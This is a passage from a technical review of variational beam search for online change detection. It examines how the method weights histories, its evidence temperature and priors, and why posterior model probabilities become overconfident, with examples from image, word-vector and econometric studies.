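| B, no change | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| B, change | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

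The published product makes "A, change" the leading explanation, although A predicted the batch badly with or without a change. The probability of a change, summed over both histories, is 0.44 instead of 0.25. Within each history, $m$ is still correct (0.6 for A and 0.2 for B) because the missing factor cancels between two continuations of the same history. The omission therefore does not affect greedy search.

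A beam loses most of the benefit of waiting for more data, because the two continuations of a history together hold exactly their parent's share, whatever the data, until the algorithm discards something. Discarding and rescaling can shift the balance between histories, but only slowly. The more probable continuation of any history inherits between half and all of its parent's share, so the odds between two histories' more probable continuations change by at most a factor of two per batch. These odds shift toward the history that leaves less uncertainty about the latest change variable, even if that history predicts the data poorly.

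In the simplified step example, the published product would raise the share of the history with a change from 0.18 to 0.19 and then 0.20, whereas the exact values are 0.18, 0.42 and 0.69. Even if the new level lasted forever, the share under the published product would level off at about a third, so this history would never lead. With noisy points, the leading history can change under either rule, so the reversal at step 23 doesn't show how Li and colleagues computed the shares in their plot.

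The earlier version's text describes ranking candidates by their ELBO on the current batch, but its pseudocode passes the product of shares to the step that discards histories. Ranking by the current ELBO rewards good prediction of the latest batch but ignores all earlier batches, so it cannot accumulate evidence over time either.

Repairing this would take almost no extra computation, because the method already computes the maximized bound, $\log(p_1 e^{L_1} + p_0 e^{L_0})$, which estimates the log of the missing middle factor. Multiplying each old share by the exponential of this bound would restore the comparison between histories, up to the error in the bounds. It would also make the shares more extreme. Differences in log evidence between histories can grow with batch size, as those between change and no change can, so on large batches a single history's share would often be close to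 1.

In *ARCADE*, a later paper on robot control, Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025) use the same yes-or-no variable and weight a beam of histories by log-likelihood scores. They train a network in advance, freeze it, and update only a final linear layer during operation, so each posterior has a closed form. When a change occurs, they multiply the precision by $\beta^2$ instead of $\beta$. They tested the method on quadrotors that drop a payload in mid-flight, so the experimenter knows when the change happens.

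### Four streams with real drift

Li and colleagues also ran linear regressions on four recorded streams. Each batch held one observation, and the model predicted every observation before learning from it. Because the regressions are linear and Gaussian, the evidence under each hypothesis can be computed exactly.

| Stream | Size | Input features | Quantity predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 107,856 programs, November 2010 to July 2014 | 482 | Share of 52 antivirus products that flag the program |
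| Gas sensors | 2,926 samples over 36 months | 128 | Concentration of acetaldehyde |
| Electricity | 45,263 samples over three years | 14 | Probability that the New South Wales price has risen relative to the last 24 hours |
| Basketball | Ten test trajectories, 25 positions per second | Previous position | Player's current position |

The baselines were a model trained afresh on each observation, plain continual learning, the run-length method with its three or six most probable run lengths, and Bayesian forgetting. Bayesian forgetting moves the posterior partway back toward the original prior at every step, whether or not anything has changed. Another baseline, Laplace propagation, makes the same point predictions as plain continual learning when the model is linear.

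The first three streams were scored by the average absolute error of all predictions so far. Variational beam search had the lowest error throughout. The plotted curves for the best methods end between 0.11 and 0.12 on malware, around 0.10 on gas sensors and between 0.07 and 0.08 on electricity. The size of the beam made little difference, so the gains on these streams come mainly from being able to forget at all. The gains are little evidence of whether the shares of competing histories were right, since greedy search uses no shares and did about as well.

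The group's code repository, *mandt-lab/variational-beam-search*, records a later correction to the run-length baseline, which had added new run lengths and predicted new observations in the wrong order. According to the repository's notes, the error affected all experiments, but the new results "do not change much".

Basketball was the exception on beam size. On an example trajectory of the player Wesley Matthews from a November 2015 game, the average predictive log-likelihood improved as $K$ grew. With $K = 1$ the detected changes coincided with changes of direction, and with $K = 3$ or $K = 6$ some seemed to mark changes of speed as well. The run-length method responded to abrupt breaks between plays. Li and colleagues argue that its alarms came too late to identify a player's purpose, whereas those from variational beam search came during the transition to the next play. They judged this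 by looking at the trajectory, which has no labeled change times, so an early alarm can't be distinguished from a false one.

Electricity also has no record of when its distribution changed, so *AIBL* (2026), which tests a different online learner on these data, does not report recovery times after changes. Good predictions on Electricity are also weak evidence that a method adapts well. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that successive labels are correlated, so a learner can reach high accuracy with change alarms that have nothing to do with drift. Li and colleagues replaced the original yes-or-no labels with probabilities, but these are still based on comparing each price with the last 24 hours, so neighboring targets share most of their history.

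### A prior chosen for prediction

Li and colleagues thus used all four streams to test predictions rather than change probabilities, and they chose the settings accordingly. For the first three streams, they selected the prior probability of a change and the broadening factor using an early part of each stream. For basketball, they used ten separate training trajectories. They chose the noise variance the same way, except for gas sensors, where they rescaled the data and fixed the variance at 1.

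| Stream | Prior probability of a change: candidates | Selected | Selected $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.83 ($K=1$), 0.93 ($K=3$), 0.95 ($K=6$) |
| Gas sensors | 0.501 to 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.7 |
| Electricity | 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Basketball | 0.501 to 0.9 | 0.513 ($K=1$), 0.507 ($K=3$), 0.505 ($K=6$) | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |

On gas sensors, a change meant a partial return to the original prior, as in Bayesian forgetting, because this predicted better than broadening.

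No candidate for the prior probability of change was below one half. Taken literally, such a prior implies over 50,000 expected changes among the malware programs and more than twelve per second in a player's movements. The search could not have selected a rare-change prior even if changes were rare, so $m$ is not tied to how often they occur.

For electricity, with a prior of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.83$, $m$ exceeds one half whenever the prediction error passes a threshold slightly above its expected standard deviation. This would happen on about 30% of observations even if the model were correct and nothing ever changed. A greedy learner would broaden its posterior each time, so it would forget at a moderate rate, and faster when its predictions were poor. This is sensible for prediction, but it would raise too many false alarms to be a good change detector.

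A prior slightly above one half also sets a floor on the model's uncertainty, which may be why the search favored values just above 0.5. In the basketball model with $K = 3$, if uncertainty about the parameters accounts for less than about 4% of the variance of a prediction, $m$ exceeds one half even when the prediction is perfect. Broadening then lowers the likelihood so little that the prior outweighs the reduction.

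On malware, $m$ hardly responds to the data. The regression predicts log-odds, which Li and colleagues limited to the range from −5 to 4, and the selected noise variance was 40, a standard deviation of 6.3. Even an error of 9, the full width of the range, is less than one and a half standard deviations. With $K = 6$, $m$ stays between 0.49 and 0.51 as long as the predictions also stay in that range. Single observations and mild broadening therefore leave the change probability almost exactly at its prior, whereas large networks and large batches produce near-certainty.

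For text, Li and colleagues went to the opposite extreme and set the prior strongly against change. They tracked the meanings of words over time with a vector and a separate change variable for each word, on corpora that included 250 to 300 million words of Google Books per year. In the Congressional Record, the most probable history placed the shift of "atom" from "element" to "nuclear" in 1945. They lowered $\xi_0$ to suppress changes and so store fewer updated vectors, then measured how well the remaining vectors could date a document. For Google Books they used values of $\xi_0$ from −40 down to −1,000,000, where a word's vector could change only if a year of text favored the change by more than a million nats.

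## Variational beam search on shifted images, and dividing the evidence by 20,000

Li and colleagues found that the change variables were overconfident when they applied variational beam search to neural networks that classify images. They introduced the changes themselves, so we know exactly when each one happened.

### One hundred batches of transformed photographs

Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of photographed house-number digits. Each run had 100 batches, and each batch held a third of the training set, about 16,700 images for CIFAR-10 and 24,400 for SVHN. Every three batches, they drew a new combination of rotation, scaling and translation and applied it to all images. The angle came from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the scaling factor varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. These transformations deliberately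 create covariate shift because they change the images but not their labels. The test images had the same transformation as the latest batch, so networks were not penalized for forgetting earlier transformations.

Each draw was independent of the one before, so some changes were slight. In about one change in 20, the angle moved by less than 5 degrees and the scaling factor by less than 0.1. Missing such a change counts as a detection error but hardly matters for classification.

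The method also errs by counting repeated images as new data. Each of the hundred batches contains a third of the training set, so together they make about 33 passes through it. By the end, a CIFAR-10 model trained without forgetting has a posterior over its weights as narrow as if it had been trained on 1.7 million different images, when there are only 50,000.

The network has four convolutional layers and a final layer that outputs the ten class probabilities. It has between 81,000 and 106,000 weights, depending on how the layers handle the borders of an image. Each weight has its own Gaussian, but the 202 bias terms are ordinary numbers that training adjusts freely. Before the first batch, Li and colleagues trained the network on the whole untransformed training set. They chose $\beta = 2/3$ from four candidates using held-out images, and set $\xi_0 = 0$.

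### Accuracy with and without forgetting

The table gives the average test accuracy that Li and colleagues report over the 100 batches. For the beams, this is the accuracy of the most probable history alone.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, $K = 6$ | 69.2 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 0.5 |
| Beam search, $K = 3$ | 68.9 ± 0.9 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| Greedy search, $K = 1$ | 68.2 ± 0.8 | 88.9 ± 0.5 |
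| Continual learning without forgetting | 66.7 ± 0.8 | 88.7 ± 0.5 |
| New Bayesian network for each batch | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 87.8 ± 0.1 |
| New ordinary network for each batch | 63.7 ± 0.5 | 85.5 ± 0.7 |
| Laplace propagation | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 82.8 ± 0.9 |

The ± figures are the typical spread among the three batches that share a transformation, including any improvement across those batches. They do not measure how much the averages would vary across repeats of the whole run.

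With $K = 6$, the method made 7.5% fewer errors than plain continual learning on CIFAR-10 and 8% fewer on SVHN. Greedy search gained less, especially on SVHN, where it was only 0.2 percentage points ahead.

Li and colleagues also use Bayesian forgetting as a baseline on these images. It keeps 90% of the old precision at every batch, or 73% over three batches. A beam search that flagged every change correctly would keep 67% over the same period, so the two methods would forget at nearly the same average rate and differ only in when they forget. A stream that changes every three batches is a weak test of that timing, because one constant rate can suit the whole stream. Testing whether the change variable is worth adding would require a stream with long stable stretches and irregular changes, where no constant rate suits every period.

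### Why the change probability goes to 0 or 1

In their supplement, Li and colleagues write that the change variables become "over confident about the switch-state decisions" with a large network and many observations. They attribute this to the very large difference between the two maximized lower bounds, $L_1$ for a change and $L_0$ for no change. The sigmoid turns any difference of more than a few nats into a probability near 0 or 1.

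A very small advantage per image is enough to bring the change probability close to 1. A difference of 1,000 nats between the two bounds for a CIFAR-10 batch is 0.06 nats per image, or a 6% higher probability for the correct label. The change probability then differs from 1 by about $10^{-434}$, and a computer rounds it to exactly 1. An advantage of 0.001 nats per image still gives odds of 17 million to one in favor of a change.

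Such certainty would be justified for 100,000 separately observed parameters, but there is one piece of evidence that it was not justified here. *Variational Beam Search for Novelty Detection* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper on the same experiment, reports that greedy search detected only a small fraction of the shifts, and gives this as the reason it sometimes performed much like plain continual learning. Greedy search's $m$ must therefore have been below one half on most of the batches that followed a change. If the bounds on those batches differed by hundreds or thousands of nats, as the diagnosis suggests, the uncorrected $m$ was practically 0 when it should have been 1.

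The workshop paper attributes such misses to a weak signal in each batch, as with the noisy step function. That explanation fits batches of 17,000 images less well, because the difference between the bounds is large there but often has the wrong sign.

### The division by 20,000

The remedy of Li and colleagues is to divide both bounds by the number of observations. In their formula this is the evidence temperature $T$:

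$$m = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{L_1 - L_0}{T} + \xi_0\right), \qquad T = 20{,}000.$$

They divided the evidence by 20,000 for both data sets, although this number is a fifth larger than the CIFAR-10 batch size and a fifth smaller than the SVHN batch size. The table shows the effect of this division with $\xi_0 = 0$.

| $L_1 - L_0$ (nats) | $m$ with $T = 1$ | $m$ with $T = 20{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
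| −1,000 | 0.000 | 0.488 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.5001 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.512 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| 40,000 | 1.000 | 0.881 |

After the division, $m$ depends on the average advantage per image, not the number of images. A hundred images that each favor a change by 0.06 nats give a total difference of 6 nats and an uncorrected $m$ of 0.998. Dividing by 100 reduces $m$ to 0.515, the value a single such image would give. If the images are independent pieces of evidence, this discards nearly all the information in the batch.

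The workshop paper acknowledges that a method with this correction is no longer strictly Bayesian. The general framework of Duran-Martin and colleagues allows such weights, because it accepts any weighting function for the auxiliary variable, including ad hoc ones, in place of the posterior. But the weights need not be probabilities in the sense that calibration requires. Li and colleagues based $T$ on the number of observations and did not fit it to how often changes occurred.

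Setting $T = 20{,}000$ makes a confident change probability nearly impossible on CIFAR-10. The fit for no change can also be used under the broadened prior, where it scores worse by at most $\tfrac12\log(1/\beta)$, or 0.20 nats, per weight. For 81,000 to 106,000 weights, the total difference is at most 16,500 to 21,600 nats. After dividing by $T$, we find that $m$ cannot fall below about 0.30 for the smaller count or 0.25 for the larger.

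$m$ also has an upper limit. $L_1$ never exceeds 0, because it is a lower bound on the log probability of a set of labels. $L_0$ is at least as high as the old, unadapted network's score on the new batch, because the fit could have left the weights unchanged. If the old network loses 1 nat per image on the new batch, which is typical of a classifier that is right about two thirds of the time, $m$ is at most 0.70. Even if it only matches uniform guessing among the ten classes, $m$ stays below 0.88. Both limits assume that the optimizer finds the best fit, but they hold for any network of this size and do not depend on the images.

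### What the division changes

With $\xi_0 = 0$, $m$ exceeds one half exactly when $L_1$ exceeds $L_0$, whatever the temperature. Greedy search therefore makes the same decision on every batch with $T = 1$ and $T = 20{,}000$, and produces the same network with the same accuracy. The correction can change the results only when $K > 1$, by changing the shares of the histories.

Li and colleagues note that without the correction, almost all the probability goes to one history and the others have no effect on predictions. If the two histories at a beam's first split differ by 1,000 nats, the less probable one starts with a share of about $10^{-434}$. The published rule only divides a parent's share between its continuations, so that share can never grow, however well the history predicts later batches.

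The correction makes every split close to even, but the old shares can then outweigh the new evidence. Suppose one history has a share of 0.30, another has 0.28, and $m$ is 0.512 for both. The continuations of the first have shares of 0.154 and 0.146, and those of the second have 0.143 and 0.137. Both continuations of the first history rank above both of the second, so the latest batch has had no influence on which history is ahead. A difference of 1,000 nats matters less than a gap of 0.02 between two old shares. The rule that keeps the beam diverse prevents some histories from being dropped this way, but it doesn't use the evidence either.

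The benefit of the larger beams is therefore hard to attribute to better inference about changes. The workshop paper gives accuracies of 69.7% on CIFAR-10 and 89.8% on SVHN for $K = 6$, 0.5 and 0.2 points higher than in the table above. Its predictions average over all histories, weighted by their shares. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy whether or not the networks represent different beliefs about change points.

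On CIFAR-10, the best single history beats greedy search by one point. Averaging can't explain that lead, but more forgetting might. Greedy search detected few changes, and the workshop paper reports that larger beams detected more, so they also forgot more. Accuracy rises from 66.7% with no forgetting to 68.2% with greedy search and 69.2% with a beam of six, which is the order we would see if more forgetting helped on this stream regardless of when it happened. But networks trained from scratch on every batch, which forget everything, did worse than all three.

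### A prior of one half when the true rate was one third

Setting $\xi_0 = 0$ gives each batch a prior change probability of one half, whereas changes occurred on a third of batches. Without the temperature, this error would be negligible next to differences of thousands of nats. With $T = 20{,}000$, the prior matters as much as the data. A difference of 1,000 nats gives $m = 0.512$ under the prior of one half, but 0.34 under a prior of one third.

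Correcting the prior to one third would have made changes harder to detect. The bounds would have had to differ by more than $20{,}000 \times \log 2$, or about 13,900 nats, for $m$ to exceed one half. That is 0.83 nats for every CIFAR-10 image, close to the entire per-image loss of a network that is right two thirds of the time. Greedy search already missed most changes, and with the correct prior it might have detected none. The temperature and the prior can't be set separately, because once $T$ is large, $\xi_0$ acts mainly as a threshold on the average advantage per image.

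To see how this affects calibration, suppose that greedy search flags 7 of 33 changes, raises no false alarms, and finds a difference of 1,000 nats in one direction or the other on each of the 100 batches. (The 7 is invented, as the workshop paper gives no count.) With $T = 1$, the 26 missed changes each add a penalty of 1,000 nats, so the mean log score is 260. With $T = 20{,}000$ it falls to 0.68. A forecaster who ignores the images and always answers one third would score 0.63, which is slightly better. In this example the temperature removes the very large penalties, but the resulting probabilities are less informative than the base rate.

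The run-length baseline on the same images had a hazard of 0.3, much closer to the true rate. Li and colleagues used $T = 20{,}000$ for this method too, so its run-length probabilities would also have stayed close to those implied by the hazard alone.

### Errors from the lower bound

So far we have treated $L_1 - L_0$ as if it were the difference in log evidence, $\Delta$. Each bound falls short of its log evidence by a gap, which we can write as $g_1$ or $g_0$. Then

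$$L_1 - L_0 = \Delta + (g_0 - g_1).$$

The error in $m$ depends on the difference between the gaps of the two bounds. Two loose bounds with equal gaps give exactly the right $m$, and tightening only one of them can make $m$ less accurate. The workshop paper's claim that the change probability becomes more precise as the bound gets tighter is therefore true if both bounds become tight, but not always if only one does.

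The gaps are probably not equal here. The method gives each weight an independent Gaussian, but real data usually make weights correlated in the posterior, for example when two weights have similar effects on the output. A broadened prior has less influence on the posterior, so these correlations become stronger and independent Gaussians fit worse.

A linear model with two weights shows the size of the effect. Suppose the new batch adds as much precision to each weight as the old data did, and the off-diagonal entry of the added precision matrix is 0.9 times the diagonal entry. With $\beta = 2/3$, the gap is 0.113 nats without a change and 0.172 nats with one, so the bound is biased against a change by 0.059 nats. For 50,000 such pairs, the bias is about 3,000 nats, enough to reverse many decisions. A bias in this direction might explain some of the changes that greedy search missed, although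 nobody has measured the gaps in the actual network.

Incomplete optimization adds a second error. Li and colleagues trained the network for 150 passes through each batch, with a learning rate selected for classification accuracy on a single batch. This schedule can produce a good classifier without reaching the maximum of the bound. If, for example, the two fits' distances from their maxima differ by 0.001 nats per image, the difference between the bounds is off by 17 nats. Each fit also adjusts the bias terms separately, with no penalty for moving them, which further complicates the comparison.

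Sampling noise is the third source. The expected log-likelihood in each bound has no closed form, so Li and colleagues averaged 10,000 random samples. Suppose each sample is one draw of the weights, and the log-likelihood of the whole batch has a standard deviation of 500 nats across draws, or 0.03 nats per image. Each average then has a standard error of 5 nats, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 7 nats. If the evidence were balanced, noise alone would put the uncorrected $m$ above 0.999 or below 0.001 about a third of the time.

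Dividing by 20,000 shrinks these errors and the real evidence by the same factor, so the ratio of error to evidence doesn't change. The errors only look small afterward: the bias of 3,000 nats becomes 0.15 in the log-odds, and sampling noise of 7 nats becomes 0.0004. The division also doesn't correct a difference that has the wrong sign.

### Word vectors with no temperature and extreme priors

For their word vectors, Li and colleagues left the temperature at 1 and controlled the number of changes through the prior alone. To trace individual words such as "atom", they used $\xi_0 = -10$ for Google Books and the Congressional Record and $-1$ for United Nations General Debate speeches. They chose $\beta$ so that the vectors jumped by a suitable distance, then tuned $\xi_0$ on the first few time steps until changes were about as frequent as they wanted.

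The document-dating runs used much more extreme values of $\xi_0$. Besides the −1,000,000 for Google Books, they used −100,000 for the Congressional Record and −128 for the United Nations speeches. Taken literally, −1,000,000 is a prior probability of about $10^{-434{,}000}$. With 10,000 words and a century of books, there are about a million occasions for a change, so the expected number of changes under this prior is effectively zero. The value makes sense only as a threshold for inflated evidence. The most extreme values also go with the largest corpora, and the United Nations speeches, with under half a million words a year, are by far the smallest corpus.

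A low prior makes inferred changes rarer but leaves nearly every decision almost certain. With $T = 1$ and $\xi_0 = -1{,}000$, a word whose evidence favors a change by 990 nats gets $m = 0.00005$, and one with 1,010 nats gets 0.99995. A high temperature removes this certainty without changing the decisions, as on the images, where $T = 20{,}000$ and $\xi_0 = 0$. Neither setting came from comparing $m$ with the frequency of real changes. This comparison would be difficult for words because there is no agreed list of the years in which their meanings changed.

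### Known change times, but no scores

The comparison would have been easy for the images, but Li and colleagues report classification accuracy on these data without a reliability diagram for $s_t$, a Brier or log score, or a count of detected changes and false alarms. The only published information on how the change variable performed is the remark that greedy search detected a small fraction of the changes.

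No later study appears to have filled this gap. Duran-Martin and colleagues compare several adaptive methods on streams with abrupt and gradual changes, but they designed their framework to predict the next observation, not to produce calibrated change probabilities.

One rerun of the image experiment would be enough to see whether $m$ is usually higher on the first batch after a change than on the two that follow. The experiment contains 33 changes after the first batch, which is too few to confirm a probability of 0.999. Recording $L_1$ and $L_0$ separately would also let others recompute $m$ for any temperature and prior, at least for greedy search with $\xi_0 = 0$, where the temperature has no effect on the weights.

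## Why posterior model probabilities overstate certainty

The values $s_t = 0$ and $s_t = 1$ represent two models of the same batch, and $m$ is the posterior probability of one of them. Statisticians in many fields compare models this way, and they also often find that one model gets nearly all the probability. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, call this "part of the folklore among expert Bayesians". Their examples come from economics and brain imaging, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

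### Conclusive support for different models

The Smets–Wouters model describes seven macroeconomic time series and is the usual starting point for central bank models. Smets and Wouters compared a base version with eight variants that fix some of the parameters. Based on the evidences they published, one variant has a posterior probability of 0.99 and the base version 0.01, but they continued their analysis with the base version.

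Oelrich and colleagues tested how stable this result was by resampling blocks of the original series to make 1,000 artificial data sets, a method called the bootstrap. In 35% of them, a single model had a probability above 0.99, but across those data sets five different models exceeded that threshold.

Oelrich and colleagues found the same pattern in brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The scans were used to infer which of three brain regions receives the sound first, and the original analysis gave the left posterior temporal sulcus a probability of 1.00 after rounding. When they resampled the subjects, some of the new data sets supported a different region just as conclusively.

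Such conflicts should be rare if one of the models is true. When the data come from the true model, the ratio of another model's evidence to the true model's evidence averages 1. This ratio can therefore reach 99 in at most 1 in 99 data sets, so with equal priors a false model rarely gets a probability of 0.99 against the true one. The bootstrap only approximates fresh data and adds some variation, but the frequent conflicts suggest that none of the models is true.

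### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied what happens when all the candidate models are wrong. In their simplest example, a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Because the models are equally wrong, the posterior probability of each would ideally stay near one half. But each toss moves the log-odds up or down by 0.41 nats, so they tend to drift further from zero as tosses accumulate. Their standard deviation is 13 nats after 1,000 tosses and 405 nats after a million.

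| Tosses | Data sets in which one model gets more than 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

Each model wins half the time, although the tosses contain no information about which is better.

If one model is slightly less wrong, its posterior probability eventually approaches 1, but this can take a lot of data. Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. With 1,000 tosses, the worse model still received a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. More data can even make such errors more common for a while. In simulations of evolutionary trees analyzed with too simple a model of mutation, a wrong tree received a probability above 0.99 in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 DNA sites and in 16.6% with 10,000.

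A change probability that is correct only under false assumptions need not be calibrated, so it doesn't help much to defend it as correct given its assumptions. A Bayesian could make that defense and blame the user for leaving out the true model. Yang and Zhu consider this position legitimate, but they add that an inference method shouldn't be so sensitive to its assumptions.

A high posterior probability may also mean only that the alternatives are worse, as Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) point out in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*. They fitted mixtures of bell curves to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies. As they increased the sample from 40 galaxies to 4,000, the posterior favored more and more curves, but it did not indicate how well any given number fits.

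### What makes the evidence vary

Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the log evidence ratio, $\log B$, varies between data sets when both models are linear regressions. Let the data be a true signal $\mu_*$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_*^2$. Two models use different sets of predictors and both assume a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. The prior on each model's coefficients is Gaussian, with a covariance $g$ times that of the least-squares estimate. The posterior mean is then the least-squares estimate multiplied by the shrinkage factor $\kappa = g/(1+g)$. If $P_i$ is the matrix that projects the data onto the predictors of model $i$, the fitted values are $H_i y$ with $H_i = \kappa P_i$, and the model's best approximation of the signal is $\hat\mu_i = H_i\mu_*$. Their Theorem 1 states that

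$$\operatorname{Var}(\log B) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} \;+\; \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2}\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

Three causes of overconfidence increase the variance in the formula. The first term grows when the two models approximate the signal differently. The second term grows when each model has flexibility that the other lacks, because $\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2$ counts the degrees of freedom that the models do not share. Both terms grow when the models assume less noise than there is.

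Suppose that two models each have 50 predictors, none of the 100 is related to the data, and $\kappa$ is close to 1. The models then have 100 unshared degrees of freedom, and $\log B$ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 7.1 nats. One of the models gets a posterior probability above 0.99 in about half of all data sets. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, this happens in about three quarters of data sets.

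The theorem also gives the mean of $\log B$, which favors the model closer to the truth and includes a penalty for extra parameters. Underestimating the noise reduces this penalty and can reverse its sign, so that it favors the model with more parameters.

### A change variable compares two amounts of shrinkage

The two hypotheses of a change variable share every parameter. They differ only in how far the learner moves from its old estimate toward the new batch, so the same calculation applies with one set of predictors and two values of $\kappa$. Let $y$ be the new labels minus the old model's predictions, $p$ the number of parameters and $P$ the projection onto the predictors. The log evidence is then

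$$\log p(y \mid \kappa) = \text{const} + \frac{p}{2}\log(1-\kappa) - \frac{y^\top y - \kappa\, y^\top P y}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Subtracting the value for no change ($\kappa_0$) from the value for a change ($\kappa_1$) leaves

$$\log B = \frac{p}{2}\log\frac{1-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_0} + (\kappa_1-\kappa_0)\,\frac{y^\top P y}{2\sigma^2}.$$

As in the one-mean model, the penalty for broadening is fixed and the reward grows with the error. The relevant error here is $y^\top P y$, the part of the squared prediction error that a change in the parameters could explain.

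With the settings of the one-mean example (old data as informative as the new batch, and $\beta = 2/3$), $g$ is 1 without a change and 1.5 with one. This gives $\kappa_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa_1 = 0.6$, and the penalty is again 0.1116 nats per parameter. If nothing has changed and the noise variance is correct, $y^\top P y/\sigma^2$ averages 2 per parameter, half from noise in the batch and half from error in the old estimate. The average reward is therefore 0.1000 nats per parameter. With $\xi_0 = 0$, the average log-odds are −0.0116 per parameter, the same as before.

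This comparison is mild by the theorem's standards, because the unshared degrees of freedom, $(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)^2 p$, come to only 100 for a model with 10,000 parameters. Yang and Zhu also show that when two models overlap and the best parameters lie in the overlap, the posterior probability settles at an intermediate value as the data grow. They set this case aside as irrelevant to most scientific questions, but it explains why a larger batch alone did not produce certainty in the one-mean model. When nothing has changed, the limit as the batch grows averages −0.036 nats per parameter, but over 10,000 parameters that adds up to about −360 nats.

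As in the coin example, chance decides which hypothesis wins when the parameters drift by an amount between the two that the hypotheses allow for. With $\kappa_0 = 0.5$, the hypotheses put the variance of the true parameters around the old estimate at 1 and 1.5 times its stated value. If the true multiple is 1.23, the log-odds average zero, but for 10,000 parameters their standard deviation is 16 nats, so $m$ is above 0.99 or below 0.01 on 77% of batches.

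### Noise that looks like a change

Suppose that the parameters have not moved and the old posterior is accurate, but the noise variance in the new batch is 1.5 times the assumed one. The average of $y^\top P y/\sigma^2$ then rises from 2 to 2.5 per parameter, and the average log-odds per parameter rise from −0.0116 to +0.0134. With 100 parameters, the average total log-odds rise from −1.2 to +1.3, which raises $m$ from 0.24 to 0.79. With 10,000 parameters, they rise from −116 to +134, and $m$ is within about $10^{-58}$ of 1 even though the parameters have not changed.

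A real change of the assumed size also raises the average to 2.5, because the parameters then vary 1.5 times as much as the old posterior implies. The log-odds have exactly the same distribution whether the change is real or the noise is underestimated, so no threshold on $m$ can separate the two cases. The data do contain enough information to separate them. With 20,000 points and 10,000 parameters, underestimated noise would raise the squared error that the predictors cannot explain to 35 standard deviations above its expected value. But this part of the error has the same probability under the change and no-change hypotheses, so it cancels from $\log B$.

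An increase in label noise is itself a change in the distribution, but the error would be larger if the noise had been 1.5 times the assumed value from the start and nothing had changed. The old estimate would then also be less accurate than its posterior implies, so $y^\top P y/\sigma^2$ would average 3. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds for 10,000 parameters. Its last column shows a later stage of a stream, when the old data are equivalent to nine batches and $\kappa_0 = 0.1$.

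| Situation | Old data worth one batch | Old data worth nine batches |
|---|---|---|
| No change, correct noise variance | −116 ± 14 | −6 ± 3 |
| Real change, correct noise variance | +134 ± 18 | +6 ± 4 |
| Same parameters, new batch noisier | +134 ± 18 | +101 ± 5 |
| No change, noise underestimated throughout | +384 ± 21 | +113 ± 5 |

As the old estimate becomes more precise, the genuine evidence shrinks much faster than the false evidence. If the old data are worth one batch, the noise variance must be 12% too low throughout for the average log-odds to favor a change when there is none, but if they are worth nine batches, an error of 2.5% is enough.

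In the two rows with wrong noise, the spread is small compared with the averages, so almost every batch would give the same wrong answer. Oelrich and colleagues recognized overconfidence because resampled data sets gave different answers. A bootstrap would not reveal the error here, because nearly all the replicates would give the same one.

The error in the old posterior's width is an example of a general result. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews this result. With enough data, a misspecified posterior usually centers on the parameters that bring the model closest to the truth, but its width follows from the model's assumptions and need not match how much the estimate would vary between samples. More data reduce the effect of a wrong prior but generally not that of a wrong likelihood. The review covers posteriors over parameters, not probabilities of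 models. In a stream the two are linked, because the old posterior's width determines how large an error must be to count as surprising.

A full reset is much less sensitive to the noise variance. In the one-mean example with 100 points on each side, resetting to the fresh prior carries a penalty of 1.96 nats per parameter, and the noise variance would have to be four times the assumed value throughout for the log-odds to favor a change on average. Partial resets let variational beam search keep old knowledge, but they also make its change probability sensitive to the noise variance. Mild broadening makes the penalty and the expected reward nearly equal, so a small error in the noise variance can reverse the sign of their difference.

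### Why estimating the noise may not be enough

Estimating the noise variance from the data may not correct the overstated certainty, even if the estimate is right on average. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data in which half the points had ordinary noise around a flat line and the other half lay exactly at the origin. They fitted polynomials that assumed the same noise everywhere. The flat line was the best candidate, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted badly. The same method performed very well when trained without the points at the origin.

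In such data, the points at the origin carry no information about the slope or the higher terms, but they halve the average noise variance, so the informative points have twice the variance that the model assumes. Under the shrinkage formula with $\kappa_0 = 0.5$, the log-odds of the change variable then average +0.088 per parameter when nothing has changed. With 10,000 such parameters, they would total +884 nats, even though the model's noise variance is correct on average.

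Li and colleagues chose the noise variance by predictive performance, which is a weak check on its value. For electricity prices, 0.01 worked best for plain continual learning, and they used it for all the other methods too. It was the smallest value they tried. In plain continual learning, the noise variance affects the point predictions only through the strength of the initial prior, which hardly matters after thousands of observations, so the search gave little information about the noise.

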